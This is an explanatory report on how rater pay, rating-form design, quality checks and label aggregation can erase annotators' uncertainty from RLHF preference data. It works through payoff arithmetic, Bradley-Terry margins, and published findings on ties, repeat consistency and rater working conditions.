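# How annotator pay, rating forms and quality checks affect the uncertainty recorded in preference data

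## How does a rater's judgement become training data, and where can doubt get lost?

A large language model starts as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and much of this training has relied on people's judgements of which answers are better. Companies pay people, called raters, to make these judgements. In each comparison, a rater reads one prompt with two answers and says which answer is better. Companies collect many comparisons as preference data, and the best-known way to train a model on this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

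A rater may be unsure which of two answers is better, because they are about equally good or because the topic lies outside what the rater knows, but still has to click something before the next item appears. If the data records only a win for one answer, a guess looks the same as a considered judgement. It is less clear whether this makes the finished models overconfident, because some of the steps between the click and the model can restore doubt that a single click leaves out.

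For example, a rater who has never baked bread might compare two answers to the prompt "Why didn't my sourdough rise?" Answer A attributes the problem to a weak starter and gives a fix. Answer B gives the same fix, but it opens with "I'm not sure without knowing how warm your kitchen is" and adds a second possible cause.

### The click

The two answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related model. The rater only compares them, so an answer can win by being less wrong even when both are wrong, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

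The form limits what the rater can express. A five-point form runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", where a tie is a judgement that neither answer is better. Anthropic's 2022 form for its early Claude models had eight points, so it had no midpoint. It combined a forced choice (the rater must pick one of the two answers) with a strength scale (the rater also says how much better the chosen answer is). The non-baker could at least have clicked the weakest preference for A. But Lambert notes that the project then reduced each eight-point rating to a single winner before training on it, and reports in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that almost everyone does the same. Doubt can therefore be lost when the form gives the rater no way to express it, or just afterwards, when the developer discards what the rater did express.

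Pay also affects the rater's click, because someone who earns a fixed sum per comparison loses money by spending longer on a close one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure and ambiguity among the conditions under which people make these judgements, and adds that two reasonable raters may disagree.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the rater as someone who either reads a pair carefully or flips a coin. A careful label is a draw from the preferences of the whole population, so if 70% of people would choose A, A wins with probability 0.7. If half the labels are coin flips, A wins 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5). Coin flips therefore make the data look less certain than people are. Careless work can inflate certainty only if the guesses lean the same way, for example if everyone who knew nothing about bread picked the answer that sounded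 surer.

### Four states behind the same click

A click on A can come from raters in quite different positions.

| State of the rater | In the sourdough comparison | What could change the click |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | A baker finds the advice in both equally useful | Any trivial difference; a tie is the accurate record |
| The rater cannot tell | One answer is better, but the rater knows too little about bread to see which | More time, a reference book, an expert |
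| The rater has no opinion | The rater has never cared whether advice sounds firm or cautious, and makes up a view on the spot | The order of the answers, the wording of the question |
| The rater is sure, but others differ | This rater wants one clear fix; another wants all the likely causes | A different rater |

Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. If a rating form offers a "tie" button but no "don't know" button, raters who can't tell which answer is better have to use the same button as raters who find the answers equal. Neither button captures the uncertainty when a rater is sure but others disagree. That rater has no doubt to report, so the uncertainty appears only when someone compares several raters' choices.

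Raters' choices may not show what kind of uncertainty lies behind them. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, each of the 100 may have leaned slightly towards A, or 60 may have been certain of A and 40 certain of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when raters differ, no finite dataset of choices between two answers is enough to recover their mix of preferences. Recovering it requires rankings of at least three answers.

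### Checking and combining

Someone usually checks the raters before their labels go into training. The checks can include questions with known answers mixed into the work, or an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that when OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, agreeing with the researchers on less than 75% of items counted against a candidate. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a small number for very poor work.

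Quality checks can remove doubt from the data in two ways. A rater who sees a tie fails a check question whose answer key lists a winner, and may learn to pick one. And when a company drops raters who disagree too often, it also loses the record of their disagreement. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test if raters stand in for the designers or report on matters of fact, but not if they represent the public, because the aim is then to measure the spread of opinion. Liu and colleagues argue that preference data typically has no true label, since people may legitimately prefer different answers, so quality-control methods from tasks such as image labelling do not carry over easily.

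If several raters judged the same pair, the developer has to combine their judgements. If three of five chose A, a majority vote produces a hard label, which records only that A won. Recording the proportion instead produces a soft label of 60% for A. Coyne finds hard labels defensible for objective facts, where a majority of independent judges tends to be right, and soft labels more fitting for community standards. Majority voting can also make a model trained on the labels more certain. If only one rater saw the pair, that rater's choice becomes the hard label.

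Neither method of combining judgements produces a neutral "human preference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons produce one score, which depends on who judged what, how the labels were modelled and which training formula the developer used.

### From labels to scores

The next step is to train a reward model, which learns from comparisons to give each answer a score. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

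P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Only the difference between the scores counts; adding ten points to both changes nothing. That difference is the margin. Turning the formula round gives the margin that goes with any probability, ln(P/(1 - P)):

| Probability that A beats B | Margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

So a reward model that scores the two sourdough answers 0.41 apart predicts that about six in ten raters would choose the higher-scoring one, while a gap of 2.20 corresponds to nine in ten.

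Training sets the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The online edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, derives the loss for a hard label as the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.51 at 0.41, 0.11 at 2.20 and 0.01 at 4.60, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A lone hard label for A therefore pushes the margin upwards without limit, and it pushes equally hard whether the rater was certain or guessing.

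Conflicting labels limit how large the margin grows. If the same pair appears a hundred times, with 60 wins for A and 40 for B, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, which correctly represents a 60% chance that A is preferred. Labels on similar pairs can have the same effect. Developers also commonly stop after a single pass through the data, which limits how large the margin for any one pair can become. Hard labels can therefore preserve doubt through the disagreement among many labels. The training loss becomes a problem when that disagreement is already missing because a majority vote has removed it, a quality check has removed the dissenters, or the raters who guessed all guessed the same way.

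### Training the language model

In RLHF proper, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Differences in score can affect how large the adjustment is, although many training programs rescale the scores first.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the same comparisons, but trains the language model directly instead of first training a separate reward model. An answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when DPO training began. Training on a hard label therefore raises the language model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Doubt can be lost at the same points before training, from pay to aggregation, with or without a separate reward model.

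### What overconfidence can mean

People use "overconfident model" for at least three different faults, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

- Margins can be too large. A reward model puts A's chance of winning at 90% when only 60% of raters would choose it.
- Stated confidence can be too high. An assistant writes "I'm 95% sure", or simply answers without a hedge (wording that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but"), and turns out wrong far more often than that wording suggests.
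- Token probabilities can be too sharp. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each candidate. It may put 99% on one option in a multiple-choice test and be right on 80% of such questions.

The measure in each case is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model's calibration, as well as its accuracy, on comparisons held back from training. This is good advice, but the held-back labels normally come from the same raters and forms as the training labels. If both sets record a guess that leans towards one response as a win for that response, a reward model can be perfectly calibrated to the labels and still overstate how sure the raters were.

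An inflated margin pushes the assistant more strongly towards whatever the winning answers had in common, which may not be an assertive tone. If winning and losing answers hedge equally often, the assistant's tone need not change, however inaccurate the margins are.

### Doubt about the comparison and dislike of doubt in the answer

The sourdough pair involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The rater may be unsure which answer is better, and may also like or dislike the doubt expressed in answer B.

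A rater can be certain that answer A is better than answer B because B hedges. The hard label for A then records that judgement accurately, and a "tie" button would not change it. If many raters share this preference, the reward model will correctly learn that people prefer answers without hedges, and the assistant may hedge less than it should. Clearer instructions about when a hedge is useful might help with this, but they would do little for a rater who cannot choose between two equally confident poems.

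A rater who cannot judge the baking advice may pick the answer that sounds sure, so the data records ignorance about bread as a preference for confidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The labels alone cannot show how often raters do this because they cannot tell which answer is better, and how often because they prefer a firm answer.

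### Human comparisons in 2026

Human raters are now one source of training signal among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside two newer methods. One bases rewards on checks that a program can run, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, and is used mostly in mathematics and coding. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and comparisons are the two dominant kinds of feedback where no automatic check exists.

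AI judges also make many of the comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI one less than a cent. He describes AI feedback as having become the default, but reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences.

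Outsiders therefore don't know how much of the newest models' preference data comes from human comparisons, and they know little about the rating forms and pay behind those comparisons. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

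## How often are raters unsure?

Researchers have no single figure for how often raters are unsure, so they infer it from how often raters change their answers when asked again, call a tie, or contradict one another. Where a form allows ties, people usually call one in between a tenth and a quarter of comparisons. When ten raters repeated their own comparisons after three days, they failed to favour the same answer about a third of the time. Raters therefore probably have a good deal of doubt that forms and pay could hide. But each of these measures also picks up things other than doubt, and misses some doubt.

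### Asking the same person twice

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 study of people who had answered the same policy questions months apart. For many of them, the first answer barely predicted the second. They had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check preference data for such answers before deciding how to combine raters' judgements. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a rater might mark down a neutral answer about a politician on Monday for dodging the question, then reward the same answer on Thursday for being balanced.

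The simplest check is to give raters the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), paid participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, using a five-point form with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first marked an answer "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had marked one "slightly better" (59%). The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance.

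Very different amounts of doubt could produce a 68% match. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody moved to "about the same" the second time. If every rater had an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other in every comparison, the two choices would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If raters were certain about 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the other 64%, the choices would also match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Distinguishing these two cases requires several repeats of the same comparison.

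Some judgements seem steadier than preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed them the same pairs later in reverse order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and scores changed by a third of a point on average.

Repeating a comparison also fails to detect guesses that follow a consistent bias. A rater who knows nothing about bread but always picks the more confident-sounding answer will make the same choice every time.

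### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers from 1 to 100. They searched for near-identical prompts whose answers the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs, about a fifth of all the near-identical pairs. More than half of the 136 involved different answers, though, so some of those gaps may have been deserved. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers then read each case and classified it:

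| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

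The 57% is a share of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed, so it can't be used to estimate how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers treated generic content, such as greetings, as a sign of a non-attitude, on the grounds that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about it. They then reported that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes, and took this as support for their categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

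It's also unclear how far these results apply to comparisons, since someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still reliably pick the better of two greetings. The 44 cases do show that some raters give the same answer very different scores, and that a dataset that records each score once wouldn't show this.

### The same request in different words

The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores for an equivalent pair were more than 30 points apart. The three pairs behaved quite differently:

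| Equivalent pair | Average scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Individual raters changed their ratings a lot for the app pair, but the changes cancelled out, so an average over many raters would hardly depend on the wording. For the reactor pair, the changes tended to go in the same direction, so adding more raters would not remove the difference.

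A single researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and that judgment is debatable. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about which degrees are common among senior executives, while the other is about where the chief executive went to college. Raters may also have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" in one reactor prompt and suppressing automatic shutdown in the other. In four other pairs, the researcher judged one prompt more harmful, yet raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 cases. Those scores are harder to explain by wording, although raters may have disagreed with the researcher about which prompt was milder.

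Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of dropping inconsistent raters. For each rater, they divided how much the scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Removing the raters with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so dropping the others makes the labels stricter as well as more consistent.

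This is weaker evidence of guessing than it may seem. The ratio compares scores for different prompts, so a rater who sees a large difference between a mild question about self-harm and a grave one can look inconsistent. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped it on 11. Some verdicts were evidently so close that any change of raters could flip them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether keeping only the more consistent raters would improve a reward model. They found no distinct group of bad raters, and age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so it would be hard to select consistent raters by screening applicants.

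### What people mean by a tie

Ties are much easier to count than cases where a rater changes their mind. The best-known source of data on ties is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitors are volunteers, so they don't lose pay if they spend longer on a close comparison.

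Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner. Ties made up 11.4% of the votes for the median pair, and 21.1% where the models were closely matched (each won at least 40% of the votes that named a winner). The second figure rests on very few pairs, since only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were close. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a higher share of ties across all 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

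Paid raters use the button too. In the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), more than 23,000 people talked to two models at once and then compared them on five questions. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports the tie rate for MultiPref, a dataset in which two specialists and two ordinary raters judged each pair of answers.

| Comparisons | Share of ties |
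|---|---|
| HUMAINE, overall winner | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena, median pair of models (Lee) | 11.4% |
| Answers with and without personal memories (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 18.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, all votes (Chen and colleagues) | 18.7%, plus 17.0% "both are bad" |
| MultiPref (*ResponseRank*) | 26.3% |
| HUMAINE, trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

The two HUMAINE figures come from the same people judging the same conversations. Participants chose their own topics, and a chat about holiday plans may give no grounds for judging a model's ethics. Participants could only report this by choosing a tie, so many of the ties in the 65% figure may not have been judgments that the models were equal.

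Tie rates depend on how willing people are to call a tie, as well as on how unsure they are. In HUMAINE, the tie rate was 9.7% among participants under 35 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues call this indecisiveness, but older participants may have been more willing to admit that they saw no winner.

It is better not to count "both are bad" votes as a sign that raters were unsure. Chen and colleagues found that the share of these votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models, while the share of ties stayed flat. Visitors seem to have become harder to please, but no less sure which answer was better.

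It's less clear that ties mark close calls. In Lee's data, ties became more common as the gap between two models narrowed. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such link in 106,000 Arena votes. In a sample of 3,000 of those votes, draws were 37% more likely on prompts that an AI judge rated very easy, and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The two analyses measured the gap differently. Lee used how evenly two models split the votes between them, while Tang and colleagues compared the models' ratings against all opponents. Tang and colleagues also report that 30–40% of votes were draws, which suggests that they counted "both are bad" as a draw. Still, easy or objective prompts must explain some ties. A visitor who sees two models both name the right capital of Australia may call a tie without any doubt.

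### Disagreement between raters

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared highly trained in-house raters with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on a form with three options: better, same or worse. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group picked a winner and the other said "same". So most disagreements were about whether the answers differed enough to record. The trained raters may have noticed differences that the others missed, or one group may have been quicker to call a small difference a win.

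Opposed verdicts can be more common when individual raters judge the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found them in 24% of examples in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, even after leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Published datasets can also understate disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that, for a later dataset in the series, Nvidia collected three to five judgements of each pair and kept the three that agreed most.

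Raters who are certain can still disagree. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass any repeat test, because each would give the same answer again.

Asking raters to judge the same pair of answers twice can therefore help to explain a 60–40 split between them. If every rater leans 60/40 towards answer A, a rater's second choice will match the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas it will always match if 60% of raters are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is.

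### Asking raters how sure they are

The most direct way to measure raters' uncertainty would be to ask them how sure they are. Recent datasets, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, more often ask how much better the chosen answer is. That is a different question, because a rater can be certain that A is slightly better or suspect, without being sure, that A is much better. When the ten raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they changed 12 of their 46 "much better" verdicts. The researchers nevertheless treated "much better" as the reliable signal and trained and tested their reward model on only those comparisons, which were 291 of the 673 that had a winner.

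Self-reported confidence would have problems too, because people who answer a survey question to avoid looking ignorant may say they are sure for the same reason. A developer could ask raters to repeat some comparisons and check whether those who said they were sure choose the same answer again.

Repeating items to check raters' consistency would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A usable estimate of one rater's consistency would require at least 15 to 20 repeats.

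## Does the way raters are paid reward guessing?

Paying raters per comparison rewards guessing, because a guess earns as much as a considered answer and takes less time. Hourly pay removes that reward, but time limits can bring it back. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about hourly work, often with time limits. It's much less clear that any of this makes preference data look more certain, since a rater in a hurry may guess at random or call more ties.

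### Pay per comparison

Suppose a company pays $0.30 for each comparison. A careful judgement takes 60 seconds and a guess takes 20. For one comparison in five, the rater realizes after 20 seconds that they can't judge it. They are allowed to skip it, but they aren't paid if they do.

The last column adds check questions. They make up 5% of the work, and the company deducts $10 for each wrong answer. To keep the sums simple, we assume that raters can judge every check question and that careful raters get them right.

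| What the rater does | Comparisons seen per hour | Hourly earnings, no checks | Hourly earnings, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 60 seconds on every comparison | 60 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Guesses every time | 180 | $54.00 | $9.00 |
| Skips every time | 180 | $0 | $0 |
| Judges four in five carefully, guesses the fifth | 69 | $20.77 | $20.77 |
| Judges four in five carefully, skips the fifth | 69 | $16.62 | $16.62 |

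The checks work well against someone who guesses every time. That rater meets nine check questions an hour, fails half of them and loses $45. But a fine of less than $8 for each failed check, about 27 times the pay for one comparison, would leave constant guessing more profitable than careful work.

The checks don't deter raters who guess only when stuck. These raters are as careful as those who skip, and earn $4.15 an hour more by hiding their doubt. Adding check questions to the hard comparisons as well would reduce the gain from guessing but not remove it. A guess on a hard comparison would earn $0.30 and lose an average of $0.25 in fines (5% × 50% × $10), so guessing would still pay more than skipping. The fine would have to exceed $12 for skipping to pay more.

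A rater would lose no money by choosing "unsure" if it paid $0.30 and took no longer than a guess. If the rater had to spend another 40 seconds explaining their doubt, hourly earnings would fall from $20.77 to $18.00. If the company counted "unsure" as a wrong answer on check questions, choosing it would cost the rater an average of $0.50 in fines per hard comparison, twice as much as guessing.

Companies may remove a rater instead of charging a fine. If three failed checks led to removal, a constant guesser would last about 40 minutes on average and earn $36, as much as a careful rater earns in two hours. Removal therefore deters constant guessing only if the rater expects the work to last more than two hours. Projects can end abruptly, but even two days of careful work would earn far more than $36. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes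 a worker, Katya, whose project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, stopped two days after she started.

The example also assumes that the comparisons never run out. If only 60 were available, a guesser would finish them in 20 minutes and earn the same $18 as a careful rater. When many raters share one queue, faster raters again earn more, because they complete more of the comparisons.

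### Hourly pay, time limits and bonuses

On a plain hourly wage, a careful answer, a guess and a skip pay the same. This changes once the company sets a pace. If it expected 120 comparisons an hour instead of 60, a rater with only the two speeds in the example could judge 30 carefully and would have to guess the other 90. Real raters would probably read everything faster instead, with less extreme results. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that companies that supply annotators may pay by the hour but still set productivity quotas.

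Some time limits turn an hourly wage into a fixed price per task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a rater who reviewed videos for the contractor Telus. If a video took ten minutes and the estimate was five, the rater received five minutes' pay. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, described tasks that expired at the time limit and then paid nothing. Near the end of a one-hour task, someone who still couldn't decide would have to choose between guessing and losing an hour's pay, which is a much stronger incentive to guess than any in the $0.30 example.

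Bonuses can reward care instead of speed if the company can tell which answers are right. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes an experiment in which some workers received $0.50 for judging whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical, plus $1 if they got at least 80% right. Someone guessing at random would earn that bonus about 0.6% of the time. But when raters compare two poems, there is no answer key, so a company would have to base the bonus on something else, such as agreement with other raters.

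### What studies of pay and time pressure find

Experiments on pay have mostly used tasks with right answers, and the results are mixed. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, early studies found that higher pay didn't improve quality. A later one found an improvement on tasks where extra time or effort could help. Another found an improvement only among moderately engaged workers, not among very engaged or very unengaged ones. Extra effort probably helps a rater compare two long factual answers, because the rater can look things up, but it's less clear that it helps with two poems.

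In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) reviews research on labelling data for language technology in general. Citing Salminen and colleagues (2023), James reports that flat rates per task can leave slow or careful annotators with very low effective wages, which encourages speed. Performance bonuses can improve results, as Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found, but this depends on how hard the task is and how clearly the requester explains the criteria.

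On time pressure, James cites an image-classification experiment by Lim and colleagues (2024) in which strict viewing limits reduced both performance and satisfaction. James also warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and could inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". This claim is the most relevant to false confidence, since hurried raters who all use the same shortcut would look sure of their answers. However, the study James cites for it (Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined how people explore and respond to uncertainty under time pressure, not agreement between annotators.

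Time spent is also a poor measure of care. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which annotators reviewed suggested labels, right and wrong annotations both took 55 seconds on average, though slower annotators were more accurate once the analysis accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Requiring raters to spend a minimum time on each task might achieve little. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, told Huang, Fleisig and Klein that they often do something else until the minimum has passed.

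Huang and colleagues kept 148 responses to their survey after dropping 59 as spam or incomplete. Of these respondents, 73% said a bonus would increase their effort, and 49% said higher regular pay would. These are workers' predictions about their own behavior, and some added that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the requester to pay it. One said that extremely high pay makes everyone rush to finish as many tasks as possible before the batch runs out.

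The survey also suggests why a worker might avoid showing doubt. A requester who rejects a task doesn't pay for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which other requesters use to decide who can work on their tasks. A worker can therefore lose much more from one rejection than the payment for that task. A worker who suspects that a requester will reject "unsure" has good reason to choose one response as better. The survey covered annotation in general, though, and did not test this explanation.

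Comparisons between differently paid groups are hard to interpret outside experiments. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes external annotators who were paid per conversation and internal annotators who were paid by the hour. It states that paying per conversation encourages quantity, while paying by the hour can improve quality. But the internal group was also smaller and did most of the reviewing, so pay was only one of several differences. The annotators also edited conversations rather than choosing between answers.

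No experiment has turned up that varies raters' pay and measures how much doubt they record in preference labels.

### The terms raters work under

There is little evidence about preference rating itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that most public evidence about strain on annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Accounts of pay and deadlines also tend to group preference comparisons with other kinds of work.

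Varsha Bansal's September 2025 investigation for the *Guardian*, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, gives the clearest account of how raters compare answers. Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. One received a prompt with two answers, chose the answer that better fitted the guidelines, and rated any violations. The time limit for another rater's tasks, which involved checking and rating answers of about 500 words, fell from 30 minutes to 15. Google said that the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models, so the ratings may not be training data.

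| Source | Work covered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Casilli | Rating Google's AI products, including some comparisons | From $16 for generalists and $21 for more specialised raters |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Mixed data work by 160 people in the US | Median of $15 |
| 科技迷M | Copywriting, in an advertisement that led Katya to Mercor | From $45 |

Advertised rates can be much higher. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page gave a median of $50 an hour across 49 platforms. That figure covers work ranging from coding to robotics and doesn't account for unpaid time. Only 30% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they were paid while waiting for tasks.

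In the same survey, 69% of workers had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The survey also suggests that pressure doesn't always lead workers to guess. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so every week.

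Raters can't always skip tasks they lack the knowledge to judge. Google used to tell GlobalLogic raters without critical expertise to "please skip this task", according to Android Authority. In December 2024, Google told contractors that raters could no longer do this and had to rate the parts they understood, adding a note about what they didn't know. The note records their doubt, but anyone who uses only the rating won't see it. The new rule might produce doubtful ratings even where raters earn nothing extra by guessing.

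Raters also risk losing work for reasons they may not understand. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. This risk could make raters more careful or lead them to avoid any answer that might look wrong.

Some employers require raters to write as well as click, which makes guessing less profitable. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who summarise what a ChatGPT user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. If the writing in the $0.30 example took 40 seconds whether or not the rater had thought about the answers, guessing would earn 67% more than careful work instead of three times as much. But raters can have an AI do the writing. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors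 say that people have been fired for this and that reviewers treat very fast work as a warning sign.

### Careless answers and overconfident answers

Raters paid per comparison earn most by giving whichever answer is quickest. If a "tie" pays the same as picking a winner, a hurried rater may call ties without reading closely, and the data will show more doubt than careful raters would have. On a strength scale, "much better" takes no longer to choose than "slightly better", so raters earn nothing extra by exaggerating. Pay rewards recorded certainty only when the option for expressing doubt is missing, slower, unpaid or likely to bring a penalty.

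Even then, guesses inflate certainty only if they lean the same way, as when hurried raters all choose the sourdough answer without a hedge. In one illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, emotional strain affects a fifth of the judgements and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall share choosing it rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), and adding more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. If haste had the same effect on the sourdough comparison, an even split would become 53–47 in favour of the answer without a hedge.

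## Do agreement checks teach raters to answer as others would?

Agreement checks give raters a reason to guess alike, and when they do, the data look more certain. If raters can lose pay or work for differing from colleagues, the safest answer is the one most colleagues would give. Workers on some labelling platforms share guides to staying with the majority. The evidence for this comes from interviews, mostly about labelling images and short texts, and nobody seems to have measured how often raters do this when comparing a model's answers. The checks also catch people who click at random, and agreement can rise because raters have learned the job.

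### The checks in use

| Check | What the rater has to match |
|---|---|
| Check questions | An answer the company already holds |
| Repeated items | The rater's own earlier answer |
| Overlap | The answers of other raters who saw the same item |
| Review | The judgement of a more senior worker |
| Hiring test | The answers of the people who set the test |

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes three checks on platforms that recruit in Venezuela. If a worker labels the same image differently the second time, the platform's software treats the answer as spam. If a label differs from a known answer, the software marks it as inaccurate. The software also compares each worker's answers with those of their peers and treats the most common answer as correct. The description of this last check relies on workers' accounts and earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical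 Turk, because the platforms did not take part in the study.

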